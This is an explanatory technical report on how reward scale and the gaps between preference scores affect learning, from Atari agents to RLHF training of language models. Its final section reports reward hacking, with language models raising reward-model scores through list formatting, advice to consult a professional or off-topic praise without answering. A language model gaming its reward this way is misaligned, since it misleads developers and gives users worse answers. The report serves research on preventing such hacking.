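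A scale for each prompt clearly helped in this setting, but it may not measure the raters' noise. Of the 22,756 prompts in the training data, 22,112 had only one pair of responses, which is too little data to determine a scale for that prompt, so the method has to estimate q from features of the prompt and the errors of auxiliary models. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that these errors can have causes unrelated to human uncertainty.

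### Response times as a sign of strength

ResponseRank, which Kaufmann and colleagues designed to infer strength from signals such as response times, sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 at the end. It then trains the reward model to make this order likely. For two comparisons, where the rater made the first choice faster, the probability of the order is

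$$\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}.$$

If the score gap is 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower one, the formula gives a probability of 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers it to 0.22, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same in both cases. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

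To measure success, they draw many random pairs of items and compute the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned gaps. A correlation of 1 means the learned sizes are exactly proportional to the true ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. The correlation doesn't depend on the unit or the order, so a model that reversed every preference but kept the size of every gap would still score 1.

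The method was tested on artificial items with known utilities, in 100 runs of 50 training comparisons each. The drift-diffusion setting below uses a standard psychological model of quick decisions, in which a simulated person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold.

| How the simulated people chose | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
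| Without errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| With Bradley–Terry errors | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| By drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

The Bradley–Terry column shows that ordinary training recovered a fair amount of information about distances. It did equally well when people never made mistakes, so this information can't have come from the frequency of errors and must have come from the way the network generalises between similar items. ResponseRank did better, but its results depend on the simulation, which was designed so that larger gaps led to faster choices.

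Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times using MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers from language models, with four judgements of each pair. Response times performed poorly, perhaps because they included time raters spent answering other questions. Using raters' own labels of a preference as slight or clear raised accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Using the level of agreement among the four raters raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement was the most useful signal, and it is also the quantity from which Bradley–Terry infers its gaps, though here it was measured directly.

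Response times are more informative in simpler tasks. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who picked which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference in closeness was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits). A response time contained more (0.035 bits), but still so little that a developer would need many timed choices to estimate one difference.

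### When people overlook the difference

Xing's main argument is that an even split of votes can mean two things. The responses may be almost equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that few people notice. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small gap. Xing describes a person's choice between two responses by

$$\text{log-odds} = d + a\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is now the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, a is how much attention the comparison gets, and d is a default habit, such as favouring the longer answer. The idea comes from economic models in which people pay a cost for information and stop looking when more of it isn't worth the effort.

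Here are three explanations for the same data, in which 73% of people choose the first response.

| True difference Δ | Attention a | Default d | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, the response that most people choose is the worse one. Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. Any set of rewards and any levels of attention can fit any table of choice probabilities. If the default for each pair is the observed log-odds minus *a* times the difference in reward, the formula reproduces every probability exactly. More labels of the same kind can't resolve this, because all these explanations predict the same labels. If there are no default habits, the majority choices reveal the order of the rewards, but any rewards in that order still fit the data with suitable levels of attention.

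The proof depends on letting attention and habits differ freely from pair to pair. If attention were the same for every pair and there were no habits, Bradley–Terry gaps would be exactly proportional to the true ones. In practice, the harm depends on how much attention varies and whether it is lower for the errors that matter most.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and most people prefer the better answer in each pair: 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because C's faults are easy to see next to B. The log-odds are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2. No set of scores fits all three, because if A is 0.4 above B and B is 2 above C, A must be 2.4 above C, not 0.4. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best fit is about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B above A.

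Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The part of the log-odds that no scores could reproduce was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing notes that it could have arisen because the data pool different voters and prompts. The test can only find inconsistent distortions. If people always overlooked the same kind of error, or always favoured longer answers, the votes could fit a set of scores perfectly and the scores would still be wrong.

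### A measurement that would settle it

CardinalPrefs has prices but only one rater for each training pair, while HelpSteer and MultiPref have several raters but only coarse labels of preference strength. A decisive study would need many people to judge the same pairs, and an independent measure of how much each difference is worth to them.

Khorasani and colleagues prove a result that suggests how to measure strength of preference. If the same pair of responses appears with two different known margins, both the scale and the gap can be worked out. The margin could be a payment. Suppose people choose between a better response and a worse one that comes with m dollars, and their log-odds of choosing the better response are (Δ − m)/q, where Δ is the dollar value of the improvement and q is the scale. For one pair, 95% choose the better response when there is no payment, and 88% do when the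 worse one comes with $1. The log-odds have fallen from about 3 to about 2, so q is 1 and the improvement is worth $3. For another pair, 95% again choose the better response without a payment, but it takes $10 to reduce this to 88%, so q is 10 and the improvement is worth $30. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the unpaid choices would give both pairs a score gap of 3.

The payments would have to be real, and participants would have to ask their own questions, so that they had a use for the answers. Even then, the experiment would measure only the value of differences that participants notice. To include the differences they miss, researchers could give half of them an expert's note on each response, listing errors as serious as a wrong dose and as minor as a typo, and see which values change. Scores trained on ordinary labels would measure strength of preference if the score gaps rose in proportion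 to the informed group's dollar values, but not if pairs with equal gaps turned out to be worth $3 and $30.

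## Does rescaling rewards change what agents do in games and simulated control?

Researchers who experiment on games don't have to measure what people value, because the game supplies a score. They can change the rewards an agent trains on and then judge its play by the original score.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can determine whether training finds that policy. Clipping or squashing large rewards changes the ratios between rewards, so it can also change which policy is best.

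### Clipped rewards in Atari games

In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play many Atari games with the same settings for every game. It estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Using the same settings was hard because scores differ so much between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, so a learning rate that suits one game may be far too large or too small for the other.

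DQN's designers therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. This changes nothing in Pong, where all rewards are already within that range. But in most Atari games, most rewards fall outside it, so an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores instead of how much, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost or a pellet gives a clipped reward of 1. If an agent has time to eat either ten pellets or one ghost, it gets more reward for the pellets, even if the ghost is worth far more points.

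Clipping also only partly solves the original problem. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical length of the gradient in each of 57 games, using an improved version of DQN. Without clipping, the lengths for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude. With clipping, they still spanned almost four, because some games give rewards much more often than others.

### How Pop-Art works

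Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called Pop-Art, which keeps the original rewards and adjusts the scale on which the network learns. The network learns from targets, each of which is a reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state. For each new target, Pop-Art does three things:

1. It updates a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets.
2. It adjusts the last layer of the network so that the change in μ and σ doesn't alter any prediction.
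3. It trains the network to predict (target − μ)/σ.

If h(x) stands for the outputs of the lower layers, the prediction in the game's own units is

$$v(x) = \sigma\,\big(w\cdot h(x)+b\big)+\mu.$$

When μ and σ change to μ′ and σ′, step 2 replaces the weights and the constant term with

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and the network predicts 50 for some state. Large new targets then raise μ to 10 and σ to 20. Without step 2, the prediction would jump to 20 × 50 + 10 = 1,010, although nothing about that state has changed. Step 2 changes the normalised output to 2, so the prediction stays at 20 × 2 + 10 = 50.

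Updating the statistics first protects the network from an unexpectedly large reward, because the reward increases σ before the network learns from it. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, the normalised target cannot exceed 100 in size, however large the reward.

Large targets cause a further problem in the lower layers. With plain gradient descent on a squared error, the update to the last layer is proportional to the prediction error, but the update to the lower layers is proportional to the error times the last layer's weights. Suppose the error is 3 and a weight is 5, so their product is 15. If all the targets double, the weight has to grow to about 10 to double the predictions, and the typical error grows to 6. The product is now 60, so the updates to the lower layers have quadrupled. The last layer's updates only double, in proportion to its weights. The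 lower layers don't need to change faster, because the last layer's larger weights already scale up the predictions. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that Pop-Art has the same effect as dividing the lower layers' updates by σ².

With Pop-Art, the typical gradient lengths for 95% of the games fell roughly between 1 and 20.

### What agents did without clipping

Pop-Art changes the units in which the network learns but not the goal, so differences in play between Pop-Art and clipped agents most likely come from removing the clipping. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. Scores also rose sharply in Centipede and Gopher, and in Frostbite they rose from less than half of human level to nearly human level.

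Pop-Art did worse in other games, including Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent, which received a more accurate reward for each event, learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This safer strategy earned more points in the long run, but neither agent could take that into account because their discount factor of 0.99 limited them to looking about a dozen seconds ahead.

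The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the agent trained on clipped rewards in 32 of the 57 games. Its average score, relative to human play, was 34 percentage points higher, but the median difference was 0.4 points, so a few games account for most of the gain.

Clipping did better in later comparisons. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), used A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a value estimate together. On Atari, A2C performed very poorly with raw rewards, much better with Pop-Art, and better still overall with clipping. *Return-based Scaling*, by Schaul and colleagues, also reports that clipping had the best average score among several methods, even though it makes games such as Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve. In Bowling, for example, clipping gives a strike no more reward than knocking down a single pin.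 Schaul and colleagues suggest that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

Hessel and van Hasselt's team also tested their agents on 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning. An agent with Pop-Art and several other adaptive components did much better than one with the usual Atari settings, which include clipping. The rewards in these tasks already lie between 0 and 1, where clipping has no effect, so the difference must come from Pop-Art's normalisation or the other components and isn't evidence against clipping.

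### One network for 57 games

The scale of rewards matters more when a single network learns many games at once. In an actor-critic algorithm such as A2C, a game with large scores produces large updates and can dominate what the network learns. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) calculated a separate mean and standard deviation of returns for each game, and used them to normalise the updates to both the policy and the value estimates. The mean return rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling.

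They added this to IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that learns from many copies of the games in parallel. The results below are on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%.

| Agent | Median score with clipping | Median score without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | about 60% | near 0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

Without clipping or Pop-Art, the agent learned nothing in at least half of the games. The 101% score depends somewhat on the test, since the same agent scored 107% when games began with random moves and 94% when they began from positions in human play. Separate value estimates for each game did not explain the gain, because an agent with separate estimates but no normalisation did slightly worse than plain IMPALA.

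Dividing rewards by a game's own standard deviation doesn't change the best way to play that game. But the divisor differs between games, so when several games train the same network, the method changes how much each one influences it.

Several estimates can compete even within one game. Schaul and colleagues trained a network with ten value estimates, for five discount factors and for both clipped and unclipped rewards. They divided each estimate's errors by a number σ, where

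$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(R)+\mathrm{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

R is the reward per step and G is the return. The discount factor γ varies because it drops to zero when an episode ends. If an episode lasts 100 steps and γ is otherwise close to 1, the variance of γ is about 0.01. With a reward variance of 1 and returns of about 50, σ² is about 1 + 0.01 × 2,500 = 26, and σ is about 5.1. Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises σ to about 51, so the errors divided by σ stay the same size.

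This scaling greatly improved the agent with ten estimates but made no meaningful difference to an agent with one. Schaul and colleagues attribute the second result mainly to Adam, which already compensates for a constant multiple but can't rebalance ten terms in the same gradient. The comparison covered all 57 games but used only one training run for each.

The experiments also show a drawback of Pop-Art's quick adjustments. In Asterix, the score counter resets to zero at 1,000,000, so the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's statistics jumped after these resets and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, while statistics based on all past data stayed stable.

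In Skiing, the problem is where zero lies on the reward scale, rather than the size of the unit. The game gives a large negative reward at every step, but a new network's value estimates start near zero, and the agent took up to 500 million frames to correct them. When Schaul and colleagues started the estimates near the average return, the agent learned faster and passed human level within 2 billion frames.

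### Squashing large values

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, chose a compromise between clipping and raw rewards. Their agent learns a compressed version of each action's value, using a function that Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\big)+\varepsilon x.$$

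Here ε is a small positive number. Leaving out the last term, h turns 100 into about 9 and 10,000 into 99. To form a target, the agent undoes the compression for the next state's value, adds the reward, and compresses the result again:

$$h\Big(r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}h^{-1}\big(\tilde Q(s',a')\big)\Big).$$

Q̃ is the compressed value. Unlike clipping, h always maps a larger return to a larger value, so eating a ghost still counts for more than eating a pellet. If nothing in the game depends on chance, the best policy stays the same.

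When outcomes do depend on chance, squashing can make the agent cautious, as a square-root utility would, because the network learns the average of the squashed values. For example, the agent would take a sure 40 (5.4 after squashing) over an even gamble between 100 and 0 (an average of 4.5 after squashing).

According to Dann and Thangarajah, squashing did significantly better than Pop-Art on Atari and became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards there. *Agent57* (2020), whose agent outperformed the Atari human benchmark, uses a squashing function.

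DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, uses a stronger compression called symlog:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1).$$

Symlog turns 100 into 4.6 and 10,000 into 9.2. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, uses this squashing as one of its techniques for learning very different tasks with fixed settings. But stronger compression can distort averages more. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) describes a version in which a network learns to predict the symlog of the return by minimizing squared error, and the program then reverses the compression. For the gamble between 100 and 0, the network would learn the average of 4.6 and 0, which converts back to a return of about 9 instead of 50. The square-root function would give about 30.

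### Large and small rewards in the same game

Multiplying all rewards by a constant cannot help when large and small rewards occur in the same game. Dann and Thangarajah built two games to test this. *Ponglantis* starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where the rewards are about 1,000 times larger, after the agent scores 10 points. In *Exponential Pong*, each reward is multiplied by 2ⁿ, where n is the agent's current score.

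In *Ponglantis*, Pop-Art made no real progress past the Pong phase. Dann and Thangarajah think that once the agent reached Atlantis, σ grew so much that the rewards from Pong became too small to learn from, even though the agent had to win at Pong to reach Atlantis. An agent with square-root squashing made some progress in Atlantis. Both agents essentially failed at *Exponential Pong*, although agents of this type play ordinary Pong well.

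Their own method splits each reward into parts that lie between −1 and 1. The parts correspond to buckets of width 1, 2, 4 and so on, which fill in order. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two buckets and 3.5 of the 4 units in the third, so it becomes (1, 1, 0.875, 0, …). The agent learns a value for each part, then multiplies the values by the bucket widths and adds them up. This recovers the original return, so the goal doesn't change, but small rewards still have a fair influence on training. The method did markedly better than the other two on both games. On six ordinary Atari games, it comfortably beat them both in three and lost to one of them in another.

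### Simulated robots

Early work on simulated robots often tuned the reward scale. Several papers on DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as applying a force to a joint, multiplied all rewards by 0.1 to make learning more stable. Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, tested this on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. They got much higher returns with the original rewards than with the factor of 0.1 that two earlier papers had found best. Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, also left rewards unscaled by default, and listed the reward scale with the learning rate and batch size in their experimental settings. The best factor evidently depended on the rest of the setup, so it had little to do with the task's goal.

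The reward scale has a clearer role in soft actor-critic, an algorithm from 2018. The algorithm adds an entropy bonus weighted by a temperature α, which plays the same part as β in the KL penalty. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value, including future entropy bonuses.

Multiplying the rewards therefore changes the best policy here unless α grows by the same factor. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) reports the predicted effect on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and performed much worse. The reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning, and its best value differed between tasks.

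Later versions adjust α during training to keep the entropy above a chosen minimum, much as some developers of language models adjust β. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), a study of underwater robots, notes that this removes the need to tune the reward scale.

### Multiplying rewards by 0.001 to 1,000

The most systematic recent test is of Disco103, an update rule that Junhyuk Oh and colleagues found by automated search and published in 2025. It achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari. Disco103 carries memory over from one update to the next and keeps running averages of advantages and errors. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, asked whether the memory and averages help it cope with different reward scales.

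Luo trained agents on Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, and multiplied all rewards by a number between 0.001 and 1,000. The table shows scores after removing the multiplier, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play. Each figure summarises 12 runs.

| Multiplier | Full rule | Memory erased after each update | Running averages frozen | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
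| 0.001 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.176 | 0.996 | 0.419 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The full rule works across a millionfold range of reward scales, but it needs both its memory and its running averages to learn from very small rewards. Large rewards caused no trouble for any version of the rule. The result at a multiplier of 0.001 is the least certain, since another set of runs with the full rule scored 0.68. At the same multiplier, the full rule scored 0.14 in a version of Catch with longer episodes.

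Disco103 also squashes its values with the square-root function, but this doesn't explain why the memory helps. At a multiplier of 0.001, erasing the memory did about as much harm when Luo replaced the squashing with a linear scale. The memory seems to contain information about reward size. New agents at 0.001 scored 0.93 when Luo gave them a fixed memory from an agent trained at the same scale, but only 0.02 when the fixed memory came from an agent trained at 1,000. When the rule could update the memory from the agent trained at 1,000 during training, the score rose to 0.53.

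A2C was much more sensitive to reward scale on Catch. It scored 0.99 with the original rewards but almost 0 when they were multiplied by either 0.001 or 1,000. Pop-Art raised the score at 1,000 to 0.996 but didn't help at 0.001. The entropy bonus may explain the failure at 0.001, although Luo didn't test this. The bonus's weight stayed at 0.01, while the difference in reward between a catch and a miss shrank from 2 to 0.002. With those values, if a single choice between two actions decided the outcome, the policy that maximised reward plus the entropy bonus would pick the better action only 55% of the time.

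Luo also tried the original Atari version of Pong, but no agent learned to play in any of the 30 runs, so the evidence comes from small games, including two simplified Atari games. The next table shows how much of its ordinary performance each algorithm kept in simplified Breakout.

| Algorithm | Rewards × 0.01 | Rewards × 0.1 | Rewards × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 101% | 101% | 102% |
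| Memory erased | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Running averages frozen | 90% | 103% | 107% |
| A2C | 77% | 102% | 92% |

Reward scale hardly mattered to the full rule in Breakout, and even the weakened versions kept most of their performance. It mattered a great deal in simplified Freeway, where the agent has to cross a busy road. The full rule reached only 17% of its original-reward performance when rewards were multiplied by 0.01 and 15% at 0.1, but 146% at 100. A2C reached less than 1% at 0.01 and 0.1, and 70% at 100. The Freeway figures are very uncertain, presumably because some runs learned almost nothing even with the original rewards. But they suggest that a multiplier of 1 is not always best, and that a rule that performs well across a millionfold range of reward scales in one game can still depend on the scale in another.

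## If the ranking stays the same, do the gaps between scores matter in training language models?

Best-of-N sampling picks the same response whatever the gaps between scores, as long as their order stays the same. Policy-gradient training depends on the gaps, because each update uses advantages, which are differences between rewards. Researchers have tested how much the gaps matter by shrinking them to see whether a language model learns more slowly, and by flattening the top of the scale to see whether it stops learning to get high scores that don't reflect better answers.

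### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure gaps by the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward among the responses that the current policy would give to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two responses drawn at random:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. If their rewards are 1 and 0, the variance of the reward is 0.25. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 keep the same ranking, but the variance is only 0.0001. Responses that the policy almost never gives add little to the variance, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another.

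When the variance is low, moving probability from one likely response to another barely changes the average reward, so the objective is almost flat. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how steep it can be:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2}.$$

If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the better response, the gradient in the example is 0.25 with rewards of 1 and 0, and 0.005 with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49.

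A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't when the variance is low, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

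The accuracy of the ranking doesn't appear in the bound. In a simplified setting where each response has its own parameter, Razin and colleagues also prove that a language model can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly from an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate reward model gives a high reward to one good response and almost nothing to the others, which it can rank in any order.

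### A perfect ranking with compressed gaps

To test this, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. ArmoRM labelled pairs of responses, and they trained five ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on the labels. The five differed in how many of the pairs came from the language model itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth reward by multiplying ArmoRM's reward by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which left every ranking of responses to the same prompt unchanged.

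They then put all the rewards on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 sampled responses. They used each reward to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE whose baseline comes from other responses to the same prompt.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
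|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the model | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in true reward. The reward model's accuracy on the language model's own responses correlated at −0.76 and −0.28 with the same two measures.

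These correlations come from only six reward models. The five ordinary ones rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the model's own responses, so only the compressed reward separates the two. In four sets of runs with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, the correlation was between 0.66 and 0.94 with the training reward, but only between 0.26 and 0.41 with the true reward. In all five sets, the average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise in true reward better than variance alone.

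The advantage of high variance also comes early in training. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, true quality levels off sooner and may fall because of reward hacking, where the language model raises its score without improving the quality the score is supposed to measure. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models. The one with the highest variance, RM-Gemma-2B, always produced the largest rise in its own score. But when it was used to train Pythia-1B, that score rose by 0.47 and true reward by only 0.11. With a more accurate reward model, the score rose by 0.32 and true reward by 0.18.

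### Would a larger unit fix it?

In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues multiplied low-variance rewards by a larger number, as a developer who treats reward size as a training setting might, and the trends didn't change. They suggest that when the variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few responses may be mostly noise, and that multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise too. They also used the Adam optimizer, which nearly cancels the effect of multiplying rewards by a constant.

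Multiplying the compressed reward by a constant could not have restored the original gaps, because half the prompts had kept their full gaps. With a KL penalty weight of 0.05, a gap of 1 before compression would add 20 to the log-odds of the better response under the best policy. After compression, it adds 0.02, which raises the odds by 2%. Even the best policy is therefore almost identical to the reference model on the compressed prompts, so longer training would help there only if what the model learned from other prompts carried over.

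The compressed reward therefore left half of the prompts with almost no effect on training, but it didn't change the ratios between gaps within each prompt. The experiment shows that a perfect ranking within prompts is not enough for fast training. It doesn't show what happens when a developer changes the ratios between gaps within a prompt.

The true reward's low variance also reflects differences between prompts. Since each reward had a total variance of 1, a reward variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of the variation was among responses to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and training can't use it, because a constant added to all the rewards for one prompt cancels. For the first reward model in the table, 63% of the variation was within prompts, so its usable gaps were larger. This seems to be more than a difference in units. In one set of Pythia-1B runs, the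 original variance figures still had a correlation of 0.94 with the rise in the training reward, even when the researchers gave all the rewards the same average variance within prompts.

A flat objective isn't always a disadvantage. Ackermann and colleagues derive a link between the flatness of the objective and the accuracy of the reward model at the point where training ends. In their RLHF experiments, the reward model was more accurate when gradients were smaller, and steering training towards flatter regions raised win rates. Razin and colleagues' result is about the start of training, when a flat objective gives the model little to learn from.

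### The log-sigmoid transform

Many developers worry less about slow learning than about very high scores, which may reflect the reward model's mistakes. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a way to flatten the top of the scale. Suppose the developer wants the language model to respond as the reference model would if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, the target is

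$$p(y \mid x,\text{good}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x,y).$$

The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 is proportional to π_ref(y | x)e^u, where u is the reward used in training. The two match if u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Wang and colleagues call a response good if a judge would prefer it to some reference response with score r_ref. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives

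$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Suppose one response beats the reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10, although a person would probably notice little difference between them. With the transform, the factor is 0.999/0.99 ≈ 1.01.

The table compares raw scores with the log-sigmoid and with two other transforms explained below. All of them keep the order of the responses.

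| Score minus reference score | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | −4.02 | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Economic utility curve | −8 | −4 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.61 |

The log-sigmoid leaves gaps far below the reference almost unchanged and nearly removes gaps far above it. The choice of reference matters because human comparisons leave each prompt's zero point arbitrary, and moving the zero point changes which gaps the curve shrinks. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the reference model's responses to the prompt.

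They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with many values of β and compared models at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Models trained on the transformed reward did better at every divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a larger version of PaLM 2. These models produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two tricks that the reward models scored highly.

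Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the formula for the best policy predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score gave worse results than using raw scores.

### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward, samples M responses from the reference model and uses the reward

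$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{m})\big).$$

This reward is the reward model's estimate of how often a judge would prefer the new response to one from the reference model. It resembles the quantile reward of Balashankar and colleagues, except that a narrow win earns less than a clear one. A single reference response worked about as well as ten.

Fu and colleagues found direct evidence that, near the top of the scale, a higher score is a poor guide to whether a response is better. They compared these estimated win rates with the judgements of another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed at first, but the relation weakened once the estimated win rate passed about 80%, which corresponds to a score 1.4 above the reference.

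They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, for one epoch with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that also trains a value network. The results below include length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of user requests, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
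| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Raw score, divided by its standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Raw score, rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on raw scores ruined the model. In a similar run on another dataset, a user asked the trained model to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, and it praised Caribbean beaches at length without answering the question.

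The fourth row of the table raises a doubt about the explanation. Minimum–maximum rescaling is an affine change at any given moment, so it keeps the ratios between gaps, yet it did almost as well as Preference As Reward. Much of the benefit may therefore come from shrinking rewards relative to the KL penalty, whose weight was only 0.005. In a separate test with raw scores, raising this weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues didn't tune the weight for each reward, so Wang and colleagues' comparison at equal KL divergence is better evidence that the shape of the curve matters. Shape may still explain why win rates fell in a second epoch with minimum–maximum rescaling but stayed high with Preference As Reward.

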